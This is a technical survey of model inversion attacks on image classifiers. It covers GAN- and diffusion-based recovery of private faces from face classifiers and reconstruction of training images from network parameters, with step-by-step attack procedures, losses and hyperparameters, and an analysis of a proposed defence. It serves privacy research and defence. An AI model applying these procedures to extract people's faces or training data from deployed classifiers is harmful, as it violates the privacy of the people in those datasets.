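If alignment makes gradients more informative, training a network for alignment should make it easier to invert. Peng and colleagues tested this on face classifiers, using an attack that searches a generator's codes. As alignment rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose from 77.92% to 80.76%, even though the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.53% to 93.75%. At an alignment of 0.406, the classifier's accuracy was 91.80% and attack accuracy dropped to 69.72%. The gain was small, perhaps because the generator already discards most of the off-manifold gradient. The later drop suggests that a well-aligned gradient helps little if the network has lost too much of the information that distinguishes one person from another.

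In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) find that robustness predicts leakage across many models. They also plotted the gradients during attacks on faces, and found that those of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. They warn that such plots do not measure vulnerability by themselves, because one standard attack largely failed against a defended model whose gradients also traced these features.

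*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) tests a classifier's gradient without a class-specific start. It starts a diffusion model from pure noise and uses the gradient to steer it towards a class. The diffusion model in effect supplies ∇log p(x) in Bayes' rule, and the classifier supplies ∇log p(c | x). On ImageNet, the Fréchet distance was 5.91 without a classifier, 2.97 with a standard one and 2.85 with an adversarially trained one. People preferred the images made with the adversarially trained classifier, though these covered slightly less of the variety in real photographs. With a strong prior, the quality of the classifier's gradient made only a modest difference.

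Researchers still use adversarially trained networks this way. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adversarially trains a guiding classifier so that its changes to an image look convincing. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to keep a gradual change from one image to another close to the data manifold.

However, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that robustness improves alignment much less when alignment is measured by comparing the main directions of variation in natural images with those among the inputs a network assigns to a given class. The overlap was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

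This does not necessarily contradict the clear gradients seen on photographs and faces, because a gradient describes the network's behaviour near one image, while the newer comparison covers a whole region of inputs. A network can behave sensibly near real images and still accept a vast range of unrealistic ones elsewhere. An attacker may therefore do better by starting near the data and limiting how far the search can move, even when the network is adversarially trained.

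## Faces recovered with a generator trained on public images

Since 2020, attackers inverting deep face classifiers have usually used a generator instead of the mean image. They train one on public photographs of other people, or download one, and search its outputs for a picture that the target classifier identifies as the victim.

### Searching codes instead of pixels

Most of these generators come from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which train two networks against each other. The generator G turns a code z, a list of perhaps 100 to 500 numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator D scores how real an image looks, and the generator learns to produce images that score as highly as photographs. The attacker then looks for the code

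ẑ = arg min_z [ −λ log P_c(G(z)) − D(G(z)) ]

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the image shows the target person, and the second falls as the image looks more real. The two terms roughly correspond to those in Bayes' rule, with D in place of log p(x). The generator is a stronger prior than D because it rules out every image it can't produce. Searching over 100 code values instead of 12,288 pixel values excludes most adversarial noise, but it may also exclude the victim's exact face.

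### The first attack with a generator

In *The Secret Revealer* (2020), Jia and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Their public data came from the rest of CelebA, which shows other people. The attack has five steps:

1. Train a GAN on the public photographs.
2. During this training, reward the generator when different codes produce images that differ in the target classifier's internal features.
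3. Draw a random code from a standard Gaussian.
4. Follow the gradient of the objective above for 1,500 steps, with λ = 100.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from five random codes, and keep the result with the highest class probability.

Step 2 matters because the classifier can't guide the search if it can't distinguish between the generator's faces. Step 2 also means the prior is not entirely public, since the private classifier was used in training the generator.

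Attack accuracy is the share of recovered images that a separate evaluation classifier assigns to the target person. It was 28% for VGG16, 44% for ResNet-152 and 46% for face.evoLVe, a network designed for faces. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. A pixel search modelled on the 2015 attack scored 0% on all three, although the target networks assigned its meaningless patterns to the right people. The generator also scored 0% when used without the target network. The information about identity therefore came from the target network, but the attack could extract it only by using the generator.

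The researchers also gave the attacker a damaged photograph of the victim. The pixel search started from this photograph, x0, and the generator took it as an extra input. The ranges cover the three target networks.

| Damage to the photograph | Pixel search | Generator alone | Generator and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0–1% | 6% | 43–51% |
| Centre of the face hidden | 9–14% | 34% | 78–82% |
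| All identifying features hidden | 11% | 20% | 58–64% |

A pixel search that started from a blurred photograph of the victim identified almost nobody, even though the photograph contains far more information about the victim than the dataset mean does. As with the ImageNet mean, a good starting point was not enough by itself. When the centre of the image was hidden, the generator alone identified the victim 34% of the time, so not all of the 78–82% accuracy was due to the classifier.

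Jia and colleagues also prove that, under their definitions, a classifier that relies more on sensitive features to predict the label is more vulnerable to the best possible attack. The result assumes the attacker already has a good estimate of how common different faces are.

### Adapting the generator to the target

*Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2021) gave the target classifier a larger role in training the GAN. The classifier labels each public photograph with a probability for every private person, and the discriminator is trained to predict these labels as well as to detect fakes. This encourages the generator to produce the features that the classifier uses to distinguish the private people. The attack also replaces the single code with a distribution, z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. The search starts from μ = 0 and σ =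 1 and adjusts both, so it produces a range of poses and expressions for each person. Li, Hao and colleagues reran this attack and the 2020 method on CelebA in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024). The knowledge-enriched attack reached 63% to 75% accuracy, compared with 23% to 36% for the 2020 method.

In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) instead used a generator that was independent of the target classifier. They downloaded a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. The same generator can be used to attack any face classifier. They also removed the discriminator term because it pulls results towards the public photographs. Against a classifier of 530 celebrities from FaceScrub, the attack reached 93.95% accuracy, compared with 79.43% when they restored the discriminator term.

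Their other main change was to the classification loss. To keep the search from stalling once the classifier is confident, Struppek and colleagues replaced −log P_c with the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)) )

Here u is the list of class scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is 0.9999 for the target class and 0 for the others. Suppose the target class has a score of 10 and two other classes each have a score of 2, so the target already has a probability of 0.9993. Raising its score to 11 lowers −log P_c by 0.0004 but lowers the Poincaré loss by 0.087. The search can therefore keep changing the face after the target's probability is close to 1. With −log P_c in place of the Poincaré loss, attack accuracy fell to 76.02%.

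### Starting near the average code

StyleGAN2 first converts the random code z into an intermediate code w, and Plug & Play searches over w. It chooses where to start, and which results to keep, as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 random codes, or 5,000 for CelebA, and convert them to intermediate codes.
2. Move each one halfway towards the average code w̄, using w′ = w̄ + 0.5(w − w̄).
3. Generate an image from each code, and keep the 200 to which the target classifier gives the highest probability for the target person.
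4. Optimise these codes for 50 to 70 steps, cropping the image at random each time.
5. Crop each finished image at random 100 times, and keep the 50 with the highest average probability.

Step 2 of the attack uses an average again. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes the picture generated from w̄ for FFHQ as "a sort of an average face". It is sharp, unlike the pixel average of many portraits. The dataset mean is an average of finished images, E[G(w)], while this picture is generated from the average code, G(E[w]). The two would be equal only if the generator were linear. In the earlier circle example, averaging the points at −45 and 45 degrees gives a point inside the circle, but averaging the angles gives the point at 0 degrees, which is on the circle.

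An average code works best when the images are alike. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) reports that the average code gives a typical, high-quality face for FFHQ but a poor image for a varied collection of art. Averaging codes within one kind of artwork, such as flower paintings, gave better results. Pixel averages have the same limitation, as the portraits and trucks showed.

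Choosing the 200 codes at random in step 3 lowered accuracy from 93.95% to 90.25%. Omitting the final selection in step 5 lowered it to 80.46%. Choosing among the finished faces therefore mattered more than choosing the starting codes. However, the random choices still came from codes already moved towards the average, and Struppek and colleagues report no test without that move.

Selection may matter more when the classifier is overconfident. *Confidently Wrong* reports an experiment that sharpened an ordinary classifier's probabilities by rescaling all its scores. The classifier's average confidence on strangers' faces rose from 0.38 to 0.94 and its predicted labels stayed the same, but Plug & Play's accuracy fell from 90% to 56%. Rescaling every score by the same positive factor leaves u, and therefore the Poincaré loss, unchanged. If the attack was otherwise the published one, the drop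 must have come from the two selection steps, which had to rank candidates whose probabilities were all close to 1. The paper instead attributes such drops to searches that reach high confidence too early.

### How the generator filters the gradient

Peng and colleagues found that the pixel gradients during Plug & Play attacks looked like noise with either loss. The attack still works because the generator filters the gradients by multiplying them by JJᵀ, as described for linear classifiers.

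Each column of J is a change the generator can make to the current face, such as a wider smile. Together these changes span the tangent space, the flat space that best approximates the generator's surface near that face. The step discards any part of the pixel gradient perpendicular to this space.

JJᵀ also rescales directions within the tangent space, so it is not an exact projection. If the code affects one direction three times as strongly as another, the image moves nine times as far along the first for the same pixel gradient. The generator therefore also influences which realistic changes the search makes first.

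To measure alignment without this rescaling, Peng and colleagues used a singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ. The first k columns of U, written U_k, where k is the length of the code, are perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space, so P = U_kU_kᵀ projects onto that space. The alignment score is |P∇_x L|/|∇_x L|, where ∇_x L is the pixel gradient of the loss. A random direction would score about 0.090 for a small generator with 100 code values and 0.058 for StyleGAN with 512, and the gradients in real attacks scored only slightly higher. A score of 0.058 means the projection removes 99.7% of the gradient's squared length.

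Peng and colleagues hypothesized that better alignment makes a classifier easier to invert. To test this, they had to train for alignment before any attack took place, so they used the gradients of the class scores as a substitute, since the gradient of any classification loss is a weighted sum of them. They rewarded the classifier for aligning these gradients with the tangent spaces at its training photographs. They estimated the tangent spaces with an autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image-generation system. Storing the tangent spaces for 2,700 photographs took about 30 GB, which limited the test to 100 people and 64 by 64 images.

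To save computation, they rewarded the alignment of the sum of all class gradients instead of the alignment of each one. Their proof that the sum's alignment can't exceed the average alignment of its parts is wrong. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have an alignment of 0.71 with the horizontal axis, but their sum, (2, 0), has an alignment of 1. The training nevertheless raised the alignment measured during attacks, so the error doesn't invalidate the experiment.

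The small rise and later fall in attack accuracy, described earlier, only partly support the hypothesis. A ResNet-152 network showed the same pattern. However, Peng and colleagues ran one attack per model and report no control given the same extra training without the alignment reward, so the small rise needs replication. They also found that alignment stayed almost constant as ordinary training made classifiers more accurate, so it can't explain why more accurate classifiers tend to be easier to invert.

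### Averaging away the noise

Their practical method, AlignMI, improves the gradient without changing the classifier. At each step it makes 50 altered copies of the current image, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients. Averaging keeps what the gradients share and shrinks what varies independently between them to about 14% (1/√50) of its original size.

One version adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the image's brightness range. The other version crops, flips and slightly rotates the image. The table gives attack accuracy with the FFHQ generator, without the final selection step.

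| Target network | Private faces | Plug & Play | With noisy copies | With cropped and rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CelebA | 86.08% | 88.41% | 91.32% |
| ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | 81.51% | 83.76% | 93.76% |
| DenseNet-121 | CelebA | 81.94% | 85.64% | 88.57% |
| DenseNet-121 | FaceScrub | 76.29% | 80.47% | 85.05% |
| ResNeSt-50 | CelebA | 71.06% | 75.91% | 79.48% |
| ResNeSt-50 | FaceScrub | 71.42% | 72.97% | 84.13% |

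Both versions helped in every case, but they made the attacks take 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. Twenty copies worked about as well as 150. The amount of noise mattered more than the number of copies. Accuracy was highest with noise at 10% of the brightness range, while noise at 1% gave worse results than the ordinary attack.

The gains were less reliable for older attacks on 64 by 64 images. With noisy copies, the knowledge-enriched attack gained 16 percentage points in one test but changed by about 1 point or less in three others. Another attack lost 1 to 2 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that these attacks start from poor images, especially when the public and private faces differ, and that noise makes the images worse.

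Both versions raised the alignment score on the one network for which Peng and colleagues compare it, which fits their explanation. However, the cropped copies also work much like the jitter used with ImageNet classifiers, so part of the improvement may come from this jitter-like effect and not from alignment.

### Diffusion priors and recent attacks

Li and colleagues replaced the GAN with a diffusion model in an attack called Diff-MI. For each private person, they selected the public photographs that the target classifier scored as most like that person. They trained the diffusion model to generate a separate group of lookalikes for each person, then fine-tuned five of the diffusion model's layers using the classifier's gradient. The final search starts from random pixels and minimises a classification loss plus the diffusion model's error in removing noise added to the image.

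Like Diff-MI, an earlier GAN attack sorts public faces by their resemblance to the private people. With public faces from CelebA, Diff-MI had slightly lower attack accuracy than the GAN attack (93% to 97%, against 97% to almost 100%) but better (lower) Fréchet distances (24 to 28, against 31 to 33). Diff-MI's images were not copies of the private photographs. Their best average signal-to-noise ratio, 16.3 decibels, corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 15% of the full brightness range. It is also difficult to tell whether a feature came from the model or the prior, because the attacker used the model to sort the public faces into lookalike groups when building the prior.

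Diffusion models are also common in attacks on face-recognition embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from individual photographs. An embedding gives the attacker information about a particular photograph, while a class label refers only to a person. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes a diffusion attack on embeddings that a protection scheme was meant to hide. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) tested four kinds of attack, including a diffusion attack, on two recognition networks. Other recognition networks accepted between 67% and 100% of the recovered faces as the right person. These results show how well generators can recover identity, but they don't measure what a classifier reveals to an attacker who has only a name.

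GANs remain standard for attacks on classifiers in 2026. Smith and colleagues used Plug & Play and IF-GMI, which also searches over the generator's intermediate features and so allows more varied pictures. *Confidently Wrong* used Plug & Play and PPDG, which fine-tunes the generator on the attack's own early results to bring it closer to the private faces. IF-GMI and PPDG both loosen the limits set by what the generator learned from public images, so that the classifier has more influence on the result.

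Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. For Plug & Play on a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, Struppek and colleagues report 92.73%, *Confidently Wrong* reports 85.93%, and Peng and colleagues report 57.89%. The last figure is probably lower partly because Peng and colleagues omitted the final selection.

### When public and private faces differ

Researchers often split the people in one dataset into a public group and a private group. This gives the attacker photographs with the same cropping, lighting and style as the private ones, even if no person appears in both groups. Li and colleagues tested how much this helps by changing the source of the public faces while attacking the same ResNet-152 trained on CelebA.

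| Attack | Public faces from CelebA | From FFHQ | From FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Revealer* | 35.87% | 14.93% | 18.93% |
| Knowledge-enriched | 68.53% | 44.60% | 52.27% |
| GAN with sorted public faces | 99.67% | 96.67% | 96.73% |
| Diff-MI | 97.40% | 94.73% | 90.40% |

The two older attacks lost much of their accuracy, while the two that build a separate prior for each target lost little. Sorting the public faces apparently makes up for much of the mismatch on this network. On VGG16, however, Diff-MI's accuracy fell from 93.47% to 78.07% with FFHQ faces, so how much sorting helps depends on the target.

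Part of the mismatch comes from how the photographs are framed. Jia and colleagues trained a generator on PubFig83, which has 13,600 images of 83 people and in which sunglasses are more common than in CelebA. Attack accuracy dropped from 77–81% to 48–56%. It recovered to 66–70% after they rotated the public images to level the eyes and cropped out the background. Using one tenth as many public people from CelebA lowered accuracy by only 6 or 7 percentage points. Having faces in the right position was more useful than having many of them, as with the fixed poses in the 2015 attack.

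Struppek and colleagues tested a larger distribution shift by replacing FFHQ with MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art. The attack's accuracy fell from 93–95% to 73–80% on three networks trained on FaceScrub, and from 73–83% to 31–40% on CelebA. The attack recovered characteristic features of some people but not others, which they attribute to the lack of variety in MetFaces. Few of its faces have dark skin, so success may also vary with skin colour, but they do not report accuracy by group.

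Similarity between datasets does not by itself predict attack success. FFHQ is closer to CelebA than to FaceScrub by Fréchet distance (59 versus 78), yet attacks with the FFHQ generator were more accurate on FaceScrub. The CelebA classifiers had to distinguish 1,000 people instead of 530 and were less accurate, which probably made them harder to invert.

### What the generator draws on its own

Some parts of a recovered picture, such as a shirt collar or a garden behind the victim, clearly come from the generator. FaceScrub and CelebA images mainly show cropped faces, while StyleGAN2 generates whole heads, clothing and backgrounds at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The generator's contribution to the face itself is harder to identify, because the generator supplies plausible skin and eyes while the classifier influences which face appears.

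Without a damaged photograph to work from, Jia and colleagues' generator-only baseline matched the victim's recorded sex 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while the full attack matched it 74% of the time. For glasses, the figures were 78% and 90%. The researchers say they chose roughly balanced attributes, but in that case a generator with no information about the victim should be right about half the time. The 78% suggests that most of the people wore no glasses and that the generator seldom produced faces with them. Reporting only the 90% would therefore greatly overstate what the classifier revealed.

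*BrainBits* (2024) addresses the same problem in systems that reconstruct what a person saw from brain recordings. It measures how reconstruction quality depends on the amount of information taken from the recordings, and compares the results with a baseline that uses only the generative model. The systems used relatively little information from the recordings, and the diffusion model supplied many of the details. The baseline was much better than most people would expect.

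No published study appears to have done this for face classifiers. The 0% score for a generator without the classifier rules out it producing the right identity by chance, but doesn't show how much of each face the generator contributes. A useful test would run the evaluation classifier on the best of Plug & Play's 2,000 starting faces before any optimisation. This would separate the improvement from choosing a lookalike from the improvement due to the gradient.

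## Training images recovered from parameters, and the loss of the attack when the data are shifted

The attacks described so far look for an input that the classifier scores highly, and they recover class representatives. In 2022, researchers showed that an attacker can sometimes recover individual training images from the classifier's parameters alone. This kind of reconstruction searches for a whole set of images that would explain why training ended at those parameters. The first such attack recovered dozens of recognisable training images, apparently with almost no prior knowledge. Later work showed that the attack's success depends on where the search starts.

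### Parameters as a sum over training images

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) bases its attack on an existing theorem about classifiers with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. For parameters θ and image x, the network has a single output Φ(θ; x), whose sign is the predicted label. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The theorem also requires that scaling all the parameters by a factor c scales the output by a fixed power of c.

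Once such a network labels every training image correctly, further training with the logistic loss keeps enlarging the parameters, but their direction settles. With very small training steps, the final direction satisfies the first-order conditions of a maximum-margin problem:

minimise ½|θ|², subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training image x_i

One of these conditions is the stationarity equation:

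θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0

The gradient here is with respect to the parameters, not the pixels. The weight λ_i is zero unless the image x_i lies on the margin, where y_i Φ(θ; x_i) is exactly 1. The parameters are therefore a weighted sum of contributions from the training images closest to the decision boundary, and an attacker can hope to recover only those images.

For a linear classifier, the equation becomes w = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i, and an attacker cannot recover the separate images from this sum alone. A deep network gives the attacker many more equations, one for each parameter. The network that Haim and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about 4.07 million parameters, and their attack had about 3.07 million unknowns. Having more equations than unknowns makes recovery plausible but does not guarantee a unique solution.

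The attack searches for m candidate images and their weights by minimising

|θ − Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)|² + 5 Σ_i max(−λ_i, 0) + L_prior

The first term measures how badly the candidates violate the stationarity equation, and the second penalises negative weights. L_prior penalises pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1.

### Five hundred images and a hundred runs

Haim and colleagues trained one network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and another to tell odd from even digits in MNIST. Each network had three layers, with 1,000 units in each of the two hidden layers. They trained each one on 500 images for a million passes over the data. Accuracy on new images was 77.6% for CIFAR-10 and 88.0% for MNIST.

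The attack used 1,000 candidates, half for each label, and ran the search 100 times with random settings, producing 100,000 images. Successes were identified by comparing these with the training images using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how well two images agree in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The best matches were slightly noisy but clearly showed the same animal, vehicle or digit as a particular training image.

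Haim and colleagues also ran ordinary inversion on the same networks, starting from 40,000 random inputs and changing each one to raise or lower the output. Most of these searches ended in similar, blurry pictures, which they think are probably class averages. In a simpler experiment with 20 training points on a circle, ordinary inversion found 7 of the points and the new attack found all 20.

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack to more than two classes. They counted a reconstruction as good if its SSIM with a training image was above 0.4. From networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, they got 101 good reconstructions with ten classes and 40 with two. They suggest that a network with more classes has more images on the margin.

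They also showed that weight decay can replace the maximum-margin theorem. When the training loss includes a penalty of ½κ|θ|², its gradient is zero at the end of training, so

θ = −(1/κ) Σ_i ℓ′_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

where ℓ′_i is the derivative of the loss on image i with respect to the network's output. This is again a weighted sum over training images. With weight decay, the attack worked on a small convolutional network and no longer needed the unusually small initial weights that Haim and colleagues had used in the first layer.

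The share of training images that can be recovered falls sharply as the training set grows. Researchers recovered every image from a wide enough network trained on 10 images, but at most 8% of the images from networks trained on 500 images with two classes. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered only a few dozen images from a much wider network trained on 5,000. All these networks were small and were trained for a very long time without data augmentation.

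### A search that begins at the dataset mean

Haim and colleagues describe their method as needing no assumptions about the data, though they acknowledge the limit on pixel values. Buzaglo and colleagues likewise claim no prior except bounded inputs. But both groups subtracted the training mean from the images before training, and both drew the starting candidates from a Gaussian centred on zero. In ordinary pixel values, each candidate therefore started at

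x0 = μ + σg

where μ is the dataset mean, g is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. As with the zero image of Simonyan and colleagues, the search began at the average training image.

Haim and colleagues drew the noise level σ at random between 0.000001 and 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the noise was often very faint. About 60% of these draws are below 1/255, the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. Buzaglo and colleagues lowered the upper limit to 0.1, which raises the share to about 72%. They also added the mean image back before comparing the results with the training images.

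Calling this a prior is an interpretation of the published set-up, and neither paper describes it as one. The attacker can start at zero without knowing μ because the network's owner has already centred the data at zero, but needs μ to turn the results back into ordinary pictures.

The starting point alone can't explain the recovered images, because the ordinary inversions also began near zero, with σ drawn from a similar range, and produced only blurry class representatives. The difference must come from the stationarity equation, but this comparison doesn't show whether the equation would be enough without a starting point close to the data.

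### Different images, same parameters

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training images are usually not the only solution. It removes L_prior and shows how to turn one solution into others by merging or splitting images.

Both operations rely on a property of ReLU networks. As long as the same hidden units stay active, the gradient ∇_θ Φ(θ; x) has the form Ax + c, where A and c do not depend on x. The contribution of several images with the same label and the same active units is then

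Σ_i λ_i (Ax_i + c) = A Σ_i λ_i x_i + c Σ_i λ_i

Suppose two training images have two pixels each, with values (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2) and weights 1 and 3. If the same units are active for every image in the table, all three sets explain the parameters equally well, because only the weighted sum of the images and their total weight matter.

| Set | Images and weights | Total weight | Weighted sum |
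|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.2, 0.6) with 1; (0.6, 0.2) with 3 | 4 | (2.0, 1.2) |
| Merged | (0.5, 0.3) with 4 | 4 | (2.0, 1.2) |
| Split | (0.7, 0.1) with 2; (0.3, 0.5) with 2 | 4 | (2.0, 1.2) |

The merged image is a weighted average of the two originals. Splitting it along the same line, but by different distances, gives two images that were never in the training set. The margin doesn't help the attacker choose between this pair and the originals, because the output is the same for both originals and linear between them. It is therefore constant along the line through them, and all five images in the table lie on that line.

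In general, an image x with weight λ can split into x + αν, with weight λβ/(α + β), and x − βν, with weight λα/(α + β), where ν is any direction and α and β are positive. The split must not switch any hidden unit on or off or change the predicted label.

Refael and colleagues' Theorem 4 shows that if a two-layer network's training images do not span the input space, then for any distance r there is a solution in which every image is further than r from every training image. In this case, some direction ν is at right angles to all the training images. By the stationarity equation, each hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so it is also at right angles to ν. Adding any multiple of ν to an image therefore leaves every hidden unit's output unchanged. The attacker can split every training image along ν by any amount, and the new images still solve the equation and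 lie on the margin.

Refael and colleagues justify the span condition by noting that real data often lie near a low-dimensional surface. Small training sets meet the condition simply because they have fewer images than dimensions. The 500 CIFAR-10 images span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,572 directions in which points can be split without limit. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, but its argument uses only the first layer, so it should extend to deeper fully connected networks.

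A limit on pixel values rules out the most distant of these solutions but leaves many closer ones. Starting at zero also helps, because if no candidate has a component along ν, the gradient of the stationarity term along ν is zero and the search never adds one. This matches the training images, which have no component along ν either. A search that starts from strong noise begins with the wrong values along ν, and these can remain wherever candidates with the same active units cancel each other out. In the linear classifier, the starting point also determined whatever the search could not change.

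### When the equation does identify the data

Whether the reconstruction is unique depends on the type of network. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two-layer networks whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power. With a power of 1, the stationarity equation determines only Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i, and with a power of 2, only the matrix Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ. With a power of 3 or more, it can determine every image on the margin, because such units are not linear over any region and merging no longer works.

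The conditions for this result are demanding. The images must be independent and all have length 1, and the network must have enough varied hidden units to determine a polynomial with N coefficients per output. For cubic units and d pixels, N is d(d + 1)/2, so an MNIST image would require at least 307,720 hidden units. The condition on the hidden units also requires their weights to span the whole input space, so the training images must span it too. Theorem 4 covers the case where the training images do not span the input space.

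*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves approximate recovery for another special case, a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer. The result requires that the network is wide enough, that the attacker finds the best solution to the reconstruction problem, and that all the training inputs have the same known length. Knowing this length would rule out splitting an input x along a direction ν at right angles to the data, because x + αν is always longer than x.

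For ordinary networks, Tansley and colleagues estimate the subspace that contains the data from the change in the first-layer weights during training, and search only within it. This removes the directions that Theorem 4 relies on. The attacker needs both the initial and final weights, though if the initial weights are tiny, the final weights alone should be a good substitute for the change. In their experiments, this restriction improved reconstruction on artificial data and CIFAR-10.

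Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, points out that a reconstruction may fail because of the model and not the attack. If the model depends on the data only through a summary, such as a weighted sum, no attack can recover more than that summary.

### Starting further from the data

Other solutions exist, but the attack may not end at one of them, so Refael and colleagues tested what happens when the search starts further away. They drew 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and labelled them by the sign of the first coordinate. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on these points, then ran the attack from starting points on spheres of different radii around the origin.

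The final value of the objective was between 330 and 332 in every run, but the average distance from the five best reconstructions to the training points grew as the starting radius moved away from 1. An attacker who saw only the objective could not have told which runs gave better reconstructions.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about why the attack failed. Refael and colleagues call the results near-optimal but do not report the objective value for the true training points. If that value is far below 330, the searches got stuck, and the true points could still be recognized as a better solution. Some of the growth in error with starting radius would also occur even if the search did nothing, because a random point at radius R is about √(1 + R²) from any given training point.

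Refael and colleagues also argue that a better-trained network is harder to attack. For an approximately trained two-layer network, they show that an image x can split along a unit vector ν by at least

min_j |w_j · x + b_j| / (ε + γ|v_j| Σ_i λ_i)

provided the predicted label stays the same. Here w_j, b_j and v_j are the weights, bias and output weight of hidden unit j. The value ε measures how far the network is from satisfying the stationarity equation, and γ is the largest overlap between ν and any training image. The numerator measures how close each unit is to switching on or off. As ε and γ shrink, the guaranteed distance grows.

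Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, although 10,000 passes over the data worked nearly as well as a million. This is compatible with the bound, which describes which solutions exist, not which one the search reaches. On a poorly trained network, even the true images do not solve the equation well. The experimental result is more relevant to an attacker who starts near the data.

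### CIFAR-10 images shifted by 0.5 and 5

In their other experiment, Refael and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 network that Haim and colleagues had trained. They shifted the data away from zero by adding a constant, either 0.5 or 5, to every pixel value, and ran the attack without L_prior. With a shift of 0.5, the recovered images kept vague features of a few training images and looked like averages of several, as expected from merging. With a shift of 5, the attack failed entirely.

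These shifts are large compared with the spread of the data. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 14 from the dataset mean, in straight-line distance over all 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 0.5 puts the all-zero starting point about 28 from the new mean, and shifting by 5 puts it about 277 away.

Refael and colleagues did not retrain the network on the shifted images. They changed the biases in its first layer so that it gave the same outputs on shifted images as the original did on unshifted ones. They describe this as equivalent to retraining, but in general it is not. In a two-layer network trained to stationarity, each hidden unit satisfies

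w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i and b_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i

where the sums cover the images for which the unit is active. If every x_i becomes x_i + u, the first sum becomes w_j + b_j u, but the altered network still has the weights w_j. The true shifted images therefore no longer solve the equation unless the bias is zero, and the mismatch grows with the shift. The same problem affects the first layer of the three-layer network in the experiment.

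The attack may therefore have failed partly because the equation no longer described the training images, not only because the search started too far away. Refael and colleagues also show no run without L_prior on unshifted data, so the effect of removing it is unknown. The experiment shows that the attack fails on the altered network, but a network retrained on shifted images would be a better test.

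Refael and colleagues suggest a secret shift as a defence. The owner would add a secret constant to all the training images and to every later input. This costs little, but they acknowledge that an attacker might infer the shift from the model. The equations above suggest how. In a network properly trained on shifted images, dividing a hidden unit's weights by its bias gives

w_j / b_j = u + Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i / Σ_i λ_i y_i

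where x_i are the unshifted images. The shift u appears in full for every unit with a nonzero bias, while the second term varies from unit to unit. Comparing a thousand units would probably reveal a large constant shift. The system that runs the classifier also has to apply the shift to each new input, so an attacker who copies the whole system gets the secret with it. A secret shift therefore provides no formal guarantee of the kind that differential privacy gives.

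### Plausible images that were never in the training set

In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) had already found that the starting point largely determines the result. Their attack searches for images that would produce the known parameters if a new classifier were trained on them. They tested it on a linear classifier with a constant term and a classifier with one hidden layer of 6,144 units, both trained on two-class CIFAR-10 data. The table gives, in thousandths, the average squared distance between the target classifier's parameters and those of a classifier trained on the recovered images.

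| Starting images | Linear classifier | One hidden layer | Recovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.12 | 0.06 | Noise |
| The true training images | 1.39 | 1.71 | Training images, or close to them |
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 2.97 | 6.36 | The images it started from |

Noise reproduced the parameters better than the true training images did, by a factor of about 28 for the network with a hidden layer. A good match to the parameters is therefore not evidence that the training images have been recovered, just as high confidence is not evidence of this in ordinary inversion.

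Runkel and colleagues then tested the method of Buzaglo and colleagues with different starting points. With random noise of standard deviation 1, at most three results resembled natural images, and those were very noisy. With the carefully tuned noise level from the original experiments, the method again recovered recognisable training images. When the search started from CIFAR-10 images outside the training set, it mostly returned those images and recovered only one training image.

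They also started both attacks from blends of a training image and another CIFAR-10 image. When the training image made up less than half of the blend, the result was on average closer to the other image. The attacks apparently have many possible stopping points, and the search tends to settle at one near where it started.

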